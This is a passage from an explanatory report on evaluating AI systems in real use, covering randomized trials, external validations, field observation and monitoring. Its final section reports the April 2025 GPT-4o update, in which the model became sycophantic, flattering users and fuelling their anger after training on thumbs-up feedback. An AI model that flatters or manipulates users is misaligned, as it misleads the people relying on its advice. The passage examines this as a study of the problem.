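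Even perfect random assignment can't correct for a developer's choice of which tasks to submit. Suppose she has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the other five, so it saves 40 per cent of her time. If she submits only the five that AI can't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers also abandoned tasks when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks assigned to them. The abandoned tasks were probably the slow ones, so working without AI looked faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away, although it thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more. Task times had also become unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

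METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

#### What METR has tried since

METR has since used cheaper methods alongside trials. In February, METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff to estimate that AI had cut the time their tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people may use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

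METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had overestimated the benefit in 2025. The survey can't show whether they were more accurate or just more cautious.

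In November METR returned to random assignment. For the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Everyone worked on the same problem, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

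This design removes the reasons for refusing to take part or holding back tasks, but it measures only the difference between the two models. A company deciding whether to pay for the newer model can use the result, at least for similar work. The pilot doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and a single task can't represent a researcher's whole job.

### Breast screening in Sweden

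The MASAI trial, the best-known favourable trial of medical AI, had far more participants. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary Swedish breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

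The results came out in stages. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis showed a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading work, and that another analysis showed AI-supported screening detected 29 per cent more cancers. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill.

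The final analysis therefore looked at *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. epocrates reports that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of all cancers than ordinary screening, which caught 73.8 per cent. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women correctly got the all-clear, so AI-supported screening detected more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

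MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than the ordinary service by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it wasn't. A press release on ecancer said that AI also reduced the rate of cancers diagnosed in the years after screening, called interval cancers, by 12 per cent. That figure is the ratio of the rates in the two groups, but it is based on only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces them.

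The result that the trial supports is valuable because radiologists are scarce, and the AI cut their reading by nearly half without letting noticeably more cancers through. The trial does not show whether fewer women died. It also cannot separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the scans, since women in the AI group got both. In countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, the comparison would be different and there would be less work to save.

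### Primary care in Kenya

Few large trials have tested how language models affect patients' outcomes. Reiter argues in *AI for Healthcare* that the effects are often disappointing when hospitals use AI. One of his examples is software that drafts doctors' notes. The best tool in a 2025 study reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent. If a doctor spends a tenth of the day writing notes, that saves about 1 per cent of the day.

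Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Penda's patients mostly see *clinical officers*, who have a three-year diploma. As an officer types consultation notes, AI Consult checks them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer credits the tool with helping her notice a baby's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. She may well be right, but an anecdote like this can't show how often the tool distracts officers or gives them bad advice.

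The trial by Agweyu and colleagues compared all such cases together. They randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers rather than patients because officers couldn't realistically forget what the tool had taught them when it was switched off. The officers saw 9,691 trial patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of doctors judged the reported events. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

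Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower in the AI group. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages will partly reflect that difference between clinics.

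Neither comparison established a benefit. The interval for the adjusted odds ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. This narrowly rules out the effect the researchers had planned the trial to detect, a halving of failures from 2 to 1 per cent, but not a smaller benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

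#### Better notes and ignored warnings

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on a different finding: when experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of better ratings for their diagnoses and treatment plans. This is encouraging, but the experts judged written notes, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Separate measures of actual prescribing showed no detectable difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or unnecessary malaria drugs.

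The officers' responses to red warnings help explain the missing benefit. In a sample of 1,000 cases with these warnings, experts rated 92 per cent of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The experts thought that 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A better model might not help much here unless more officers also acted on its advice.

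Penda already audited its officers and gave them regular feedback, so the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards. Officers at the same clinic could also share what they had learned from the tool, which would make the groups more alike. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

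Hospital admissions and deaths would have been more convincing outcomes, but there were only 33 in the trial. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial. They found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but a trial this size could easily miss a rare harm.

### When systems change faster than trials

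The Kenyan results appeared eleven months after the last patient joined, when much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result describes one version at one time. Trials of AI often face this objection, and the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed knew the problem well. Developers update models during a study, and people in the control group start using AI on their own.

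The simplest solution is to freeze the version during the trial, as the Center for Global Development recommends, if the developer allows it. A trial can also report quick outcomes first, as MASAI did with radiologists' workload. Managers can sometimes test an update policy instead of a single version. If the invented network intends to accept every update that passes its safety checks, the trial can assign clinics to "the assistant, with approved updates" and measure the effect. The result then applies to how the network will use the assistant, although it averages over several versions and could hide a bad one.

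The clinic trial can still be valid if control patients consult a chatbot at home. The assistant should be compared with what patients would do without it, which may include using a chatbot. The assistant's benefit may shrink as public chatbots improve, and the managers would want to know that.

#### Adaptive trials

In an *adaptive trial*, researchers check the results during the trial and can change its course under rules they wrote in advance. They might stop early because the benefit is already clear, drop a version that is doing badly, or recruit more patients if the outcome is rarer than expected. If the assistant were twice as good as the managers hoped, such a trial could finish months sooner.

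Each interim look at a trial's results is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. A team that checks a useless system five times, at evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold has about a 14 per cent chance of announcing an effect. One standard correction lowers the threshold to about 1.6 per cent at every look, so a trial that runs to the end needs more patients than an ordinary one. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they often stop when chance has inflated the results. A developer who keeps the best of 20 versions tends to overestimate its quality for a similar reason.

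Some adaptive trials assign more patients to whichever version is ahead, so fewer people get the worse one. But if the balance shifts just as the flu season ends, the leading version will get more of the patients who are easier to treat and look better than it is. Researchers then have to compare patients who joined at about the same time.

#### Platform trials

A *platform trial* has no fixed end. Researchers add new versions, drop old ones, and compare them all with a shared control group. In the UK's RECOVERY trial, hospitals tested a series of Covid-19 treatments this way. With the figures from the clinic example, testing four versions in separate trials would require about 25,600 patients, while testing them all at once in a platform trial would require about 16,000.

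The saving is smaller when versions arrive one after another, since each needs control patients from its own period. If the control patients happen to do unusually badly, every version compared with them can look better than it is. The organisers also have to pay for permanent staff and data systems, and some patients must go without the assistant for as long as the platform runs. As people come to expect AI, they may refuse to go without it, as METR's developers did. The platform could then compare new versions with an established one, but it would no longer measure the benefit of having an assistant over having none.

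Neither design makes trials suitable for tuning. If an update lowered wrong urgency decisions from 8 to 7.5 per cent, a trial would need about 45,000 patients per group to detect the improvement, and the developer would probably have replaced the update before the trial ended. Developers will have to use quicker tests to judge changes that small.

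## Field observation, monitoring and comparisons without random assignment

Suppose the managers of the invented clinic network decide against a trial. Four of their twelve clinics want the assistant now, the other eight would rather wait, and nobody wants to choose at random. The university can still learn a lot. But patients at the four clinics may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded, so better results there are weak evidence for the assistant until the university has dealt with other explanations. Methods without random assignment can also answer questions that trials often leave open, such as why a system that did well in tests is failing in a particular building.

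### Testing a system at new sites

In an *external validation*, outside researchers test the commercial version of a system on patients from a place the developer did not use, whose later outcomes are already known. They apply their own definition of a correct answer and compare their results with the developer's.

The best-known case is the sepsis model that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

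In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where it had an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and added little to what doctors already knew. It caught only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on Epic's definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that definition if it recognises patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored any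 score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was the wrong one for patients, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

A result from one hospital may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from external tests of this sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

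#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time consistent with the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original.

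A hospital could easily overinterpret these AUCs. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Emory Healthcare would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 37 and the University of Michigan at 14. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients with sepsis. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis, depending on the site. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

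The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on the model during a patient's first hour if a blood count is not back yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the definition of sepsis by then. They made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent means catching about 42 per cent of all cases.

Another difficulty is that the model was already sending alerts during the study. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because recorded sepsis rates stayed the same and the old version had also sent alerts. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

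### Running a system silently

A hospital can run a *silent trial* to keep alerts from affecting the results. It connects the system to live patient data, stores every output without showing it to staff, and later compares the outputs with what happened. Patients get their usual care throughout, so the hospital can do this before it decides whether to use the system.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, over 198,494 visits. The researchers then judged the same scores by three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC varied with the definition, so a developer and a critic could each choose one and report different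 but correct figures. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics.

The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department treated and sent home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from very ill patients. Counting only admitted patients lowered the AUC by the research definition from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors on the wards would see performance closer to the lower figure.

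At one possible alert setting, the model would have caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one case. A silent trial can't show whether staff would have made those checks, and it could not have shown how rarely clinical officers in Kenya fully followed good advice.

Silent running works better for software that reads records than for software that talks to people. The invented network could feed the assistant transcripts of patients' calls with a nurse and store its advice. But the nurse would already have asked about the stiff neck, so the trial would test the assistant's judgement on well-collected information. It would leave out the patient's own conversation with the assistant, where Bean and colleagues found that users lose much of the benefit.

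### Difference-in-differences

Once the four keen clinics have the assistant, the university can compare the change in their results with the change at the other eight. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. The table's invented figures show the share of urgent patients whom a clinician examines within four hours. The assistant starts in February.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
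| Four clinics with the assistant | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Eight clinics without it | 64% | 73% | +9 points |

The estimated effect is

(72 − 60) − (73 − 64) = 3 percentage points.

Comparing only the June figures would make the assistant look slightly harmful, because the keen clinics started from a lower level. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes both their shared seasonal improvement and any steady difference between them.

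The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, which means that the keen clinics would also have improved by 9 points without the assistant. Nobody can observe this, but the university can check whether the two groups rose and fell together in the year before the launch, and it should distrust the result if they did not. Even a perfect match before the launch can't rule out another change that happened at the same time as the launch. If the managers of the keen clinics also hired an extra nurse in February, the estimated effect of the assistant will include the effect of her work. The university should therefore ask every clinic what else changed, and look at an outcome that the assistant could not affect, such as waiting times for vaccinations. If those also improved more at the keen clinics, something other than the assistant probably contributed to the difference between the groups.

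The estimated effect can also depend on whether improvement is measured in points or as a percentage of the starting level. The clinics without the assistant improved by 9 points, or 14 per cent of their starting level. If the keen clinics would also have improved by 14 per cent without the assistant, they would have reached 68.4 per cent, and the effect would be 3.6 points. The gap between the two estimates grows when the groups start far apart. As in a cluster trial, hundreds of patients at four clinics still count as a sample of only four clinics.

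### Following an effect from code to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used a method related to this one to find out what happens to the extra code that programmers write with AI. METR's trials measured how long tasks took, while this study tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from the code they wrote to the software they released.

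The researchers aligned developers by the week each began using an AI tool and compared them with similar developers who had not. People often try a new tool when they are starting a big project and would have written more code anyway, so the researchers matched each adopter with someone who was about equally active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. They also tried the method on coding tools without AI, to see whether it produced effects where there should be none.

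The study took its comparison developers from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. But anything else that changed between the two years can affect the estimate. For autocomplete, the oldest type of tool, the study found about 36 per cent more *commits* (saved sets of changes). Earlier field experiments had found a productivity gain of about 26 per cent, so some bias may remain.

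The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. An evaluation that measured only commits would have shown a percentage gain six times as large as the gain in releases.

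Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. In their model, if one stage produces *A* times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. Their estimates fit a *σ* of 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code would raise it by about 26 per cent, which is roughly the limit however much code is added. The limit rises if people move from writing code to reviewing it, or if AI takes over the reviewing.

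One release may contain far more than another, so counting releases could understate the gain. The researchers therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, though hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not discovered them yet, and the researchers can't tell from the data which is true. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use.

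#### Why another study found no jump

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) followed open-source projects before and after they began using AI and found no reliable jump in activity. Average monthly commits to source code fell from 13.4 to 4.7. Activity in the main group of projects had been growing before adoption, and the later decline was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for trends over time, so the fall should not be attributed to AI.

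The two studies also count different things. If a developer uses AI to start three new projects and neglects an old one, her output rises while the old project's falls, so both results could be right. A company deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know whether it cares about its programmers' total output or about one important product.

### Usage logs

A log is usually the cheapest evidence about a system in use. The evaluator decides before launch which events to record, then links them to later events, such as appointments, and counts them. The invented assistant's log might contain each conversation, the advice given, the time, and whether the patient booked a visit.

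The main threat is selection, because logs cover only the people who chose to use the system and the tasks they chose to use it for. METR describes data from wide deployment as very large and fairly cheap, but prone to this problem and often hard to interpret. Suppose the invented assistant tells some patients to rest at home, and only 2 per cent of them contact a clinic again within two weeks. The advice may have been good, or the sickest patients may have gone straight to a hospital outside the network, whose visits aren't in the log. The university would need hospital records to find out.

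A log can also record that people stopped using a system without recording why. If 40 per cent of patients close the chat before the assistant gives any advice, some have got bored, some have phoned reception, and a few may have called an ambulance.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI, measured by the number of code changes they merged, and reached that target. Developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces, and at most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. The rate at which they later reversed changes stayed flat. But the work of reviewing grew beyond what the reviewers could handle, which the count of merged changes did not measure. Because developers chose when and how much to use AI, the study gives strong evidence of a gain but can't establish its exact size.

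### Incident reports

Some harms are too rare for even a large trial to detect. Incident reports can reveal them, because one well-investigated case is enough to show that a failure is possible.

The invented network would first define what counts as an incident, such as a patient needing emergency care within two days of being advised to wait. Staff and patients would need a quick way to report incidents. A doctor would then read the conversation and the medical record, judge whether the advice contributed, and look for similar cases.

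Reports are a poor guide to how often something happens, because people report only what they notice and are willing to write down. If one clinic reports 30 per cent of its 40 serious errors and another reports 5 per cent of its 100, the safer clinic files 12 reports and the more dangerous one files five. If the network adds a reporting button to the chat window in April and reports triple, the increase is little evidence that April was worse than March. *Real-World AI Evaluation* adds that feedback buttons and incident logs tend to lag behind events and to miss people who have given up on a system.

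The network could look for unreported errors by having doctors read a random sample of conversations each month. If they read 200 and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, by a standard rule that divides three by the sample size. For very rare errors, it would be more efficient to start with hospital patients found to have a serious illness and check whether any of them had consulted the assistant.

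### Watching people at work

Google's experience in Thailand is a good argument for observing AI systems in real use. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read the photographs. Google's system could read them in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 per cent.

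In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the use of Google's system in 11 Thai clinics. Over eight months they visited regularly, watched nurses carry out screenings and interviewed them. The main trouble was rejected photographs rather than wrong diagnoses. Google had designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable diagnoses. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, according to the *MIT Technology Review* report *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

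When the system rejected a picture, the patient had to see a specialist somewhere else on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to send each picture over the internet, and the connection was slow at several clinics. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that she had screened only ten in the first two hours.

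A system can have a high accuracy figure even when many patients get no answer. Suppose it rejects a fifth of pictures and is right about 95 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients, 760 get a correct answer, 40 get a wrong one and 200 get none. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for sight-threatening cases. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that between 8 and 39 per cent of pictures in Thailand were rejected, so a patient's chance of getting an answer on the day varied widely.

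Researchers could have counted the rejections without visiting anyone, but by watching the nurses they learned why the pictures were bad and how a rejection affected the patient. This suggested a remedy other than a more accurate model. Beede (2020), the lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed a rejected picture together with the patient's records before anyone asked the patient to travel. The researchers also saw benefits during their visits, since nurses could refer people with clear signs of disease at once.

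Interviews and observation also have weaknesses. People behave differently when a visitor is watching, and may be polite about a product when its maker is asking the questions. Most of the researchers in Thailand worked for Google, though their findings were unflattering. Eleven clinics can't represent a country, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether more patients kept their sight. An observer should visit ordinary shifts as well as arranged ones, talk to people who have stopped using the system, and then count how often the problems they found occur.

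### Programmes between the laboratory and the field

Field studies are slow and hard to compare with one another, so several programmes try to bring ordinary users into tests that evaluators can repeat.

In 2024 NIST started ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which examines the same application in three ways. Evaluators test the model with prepared questions. In *red-teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, ordinary people use the application as they normally might, under controlled conditions. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that red-teaming identifies failures that could occur in the world, while field testing estimates to what extent they occur in regular use. For example, a red team might find that the invented assistant will recommend rest to anyone who insists three times that the pain is nothing, and field testing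 would show how many patients do this.

ARIA's pilot used harmless tasks. For example, one application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for systems that guard confidential information. These *proxy tasks* let evaluators study failures without hurting anyone.

#### FRAME's plans

FRAME, a group based at Virginia State University, wants to do something similar on a larger scale. Its white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describes two projects that FRAME was still developing at the time of publication, so what follows covers plans rather than results.

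In a *testing sandbox*, thousands of people would work through realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. They would report what they did with the answers, including when they ignored them, worked around them or gave up. Software would run the same tasks as scripted conversations without people. Both would be scored using human-designed rules and by a language model. If the scripted conversations went well and the people struggled, the difference would show how much the usual automated tests leave out. A *metrics hub* would then publish regular figures on measures such as rework, the effort different groups need for the same result, and early signs of harm. A transport company, for example, could use them to decide which steps in rerouting passengers still need a dispatcher.

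A panel like this could find many problems that benchmarks miss. Bean and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which healthy people acted out medical scenarios, and found a loss that neither exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted. Panels should be good at showing how people phrase requests, which answers they misread and where an interface confuses them, because those difficulties probably don't depend much on whether the task is real.

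Panels are much less suited to measuring how much people rely on a system, or whether they benefit. A panel member who follows bad advice loses nothing, and one who is paid to finish a task may persist where a tired parent would give up. Panel members also don't work under real workplace conditions, such as a queue of patients or a manager's deadline, so a panel could not have discovered the slow internet connections in Thailand. FRAME plans repeated studies to follow longer-term effects, but doing weekly tasks in a sandbox still differs from using a system in a job for a year. The most useful check would be to run a panel and a field study on the same system and compare the results. Until someone has done that for a given type of task, a panel's figures are better for deciding what to look for in the field than for predicting what will happen there.

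#### An impact benchmark without people

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* is further from the field because it tests models with simulated users rather than measuring effects on people. Its researchers turned experts' views and 26 existing benchmarks into 809 measures of how a model behaves, such as whether it helps a student reason or just gives the answer. A language model played the user in 48,540 conversations with ten leading models (six per model for each measure), and another language model judged them.

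The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the evaluations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent of the others. The simulated users were instructed to put the models under pressure, so the second figure does not mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations cause harm. Where experts reviewed the automated judge's verdicts, a majority of them agreed with it 83.3 per cent of the time, which is two-thirds of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement.

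*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* can help a developer find behaviour that experts have reason to worry about, before anyone is harmed. It contains no users, so it can't show whether a student who was given the answer learned less. That still requires a study like Bastani and colleagues' experiment in schools.

### Legal duties to monitor

A buyer may need the seller's permission to study an AI product in use. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly signed an AI product licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The seller dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that other customers who notice such a clause could have it removed too.

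US federal agencies have firmer obligations. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, replaced a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024 but kept much of its approach. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must test a system before use in conditions that reflect the real world, write down its expected benefits and risks, and have someone independent within the agency review that assessment. They must also keep checking the system for changes once it is running. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires agencies to ensure that their contracts allow this, and calls for plans that name measurable outcomes. Ho and colleagues point out that a contract banning testing of such a system would conflict with these rules.

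The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also includes monitoring after release. But a duty to monitor can leave open the most important question, which is whether the system helps anyone. An agency that watches for deterioration will notice if a system's accuracy falls from 92 to 85 per cent, but it needs a comparison group to find out whether the system ever helped. The best time to arrange one is before the launch, while some offices are still working without the system.

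The federal memoranda do not bind a private clinic network, so the managers in the invented example would need to include in their own contract the right to test the assistant and read its logs.

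## Feeding outcome evidence back into development

Suppose the university's study of the invented clinic assistant finds that many patients over 75 give up before they get any advice, and that some of them then wait too long for care. The developer needs to know this and could not have learned it from 500 written cases. But if the developer tries ten fixes in the same clinics and keeps the one with the best waiting times, it is using waiting times as a tuning evaluation.

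The winner's lead may then be due to luck, which the university can correct for by measuring the winner again on new patients. The developer may also improve the measured result without helping anyone. The managers count urgent patients whom a clinician examines within four hours. If the assistant books everyone a two-minute video check with a clinician, that count will rise even if nobody gets treatment sooner. Testing on new patients wouldn't reveal this problem, because the count would be just as high for them. The university would have to measure something else, such as the time until treatment.

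### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the second kind of trouble with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

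OpenAI trained its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

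Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are stored tests of things like mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

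The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so good ratings in the test partly confirmed that the training had worked. Testing on more users would have made the ratings more precise, but not a better measure of whether the advice was good.

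OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers felt something was wrong with it. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers' impressions are sometimes wrong too, and a company that held back every update that a few testers doubted would release very little.

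The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a very large number of them to the problem.

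#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an extra phase in which volunteers try a model before release. The blocking rule seems the most useful change, because it lets OpenAI stop a launch based on evidence that played no part in training, even when the evidence used in training is favourable. The sycophancy tests should help too, though they will become less informative if OpenAI tunes its models to pass them.

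In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is probably an improvement, since users may tire of flattery. But someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who encourages bad decisions. If long-term satisfaction also becomes a training signal, OpenAI will need some other measure to check the result.

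All this comes from the company, within about a week of the withdrawal. It published no figures for the A/B test and no estimate of how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but outsiders can't determine how much it mattered.

### When a quick score can stand in for an outcome

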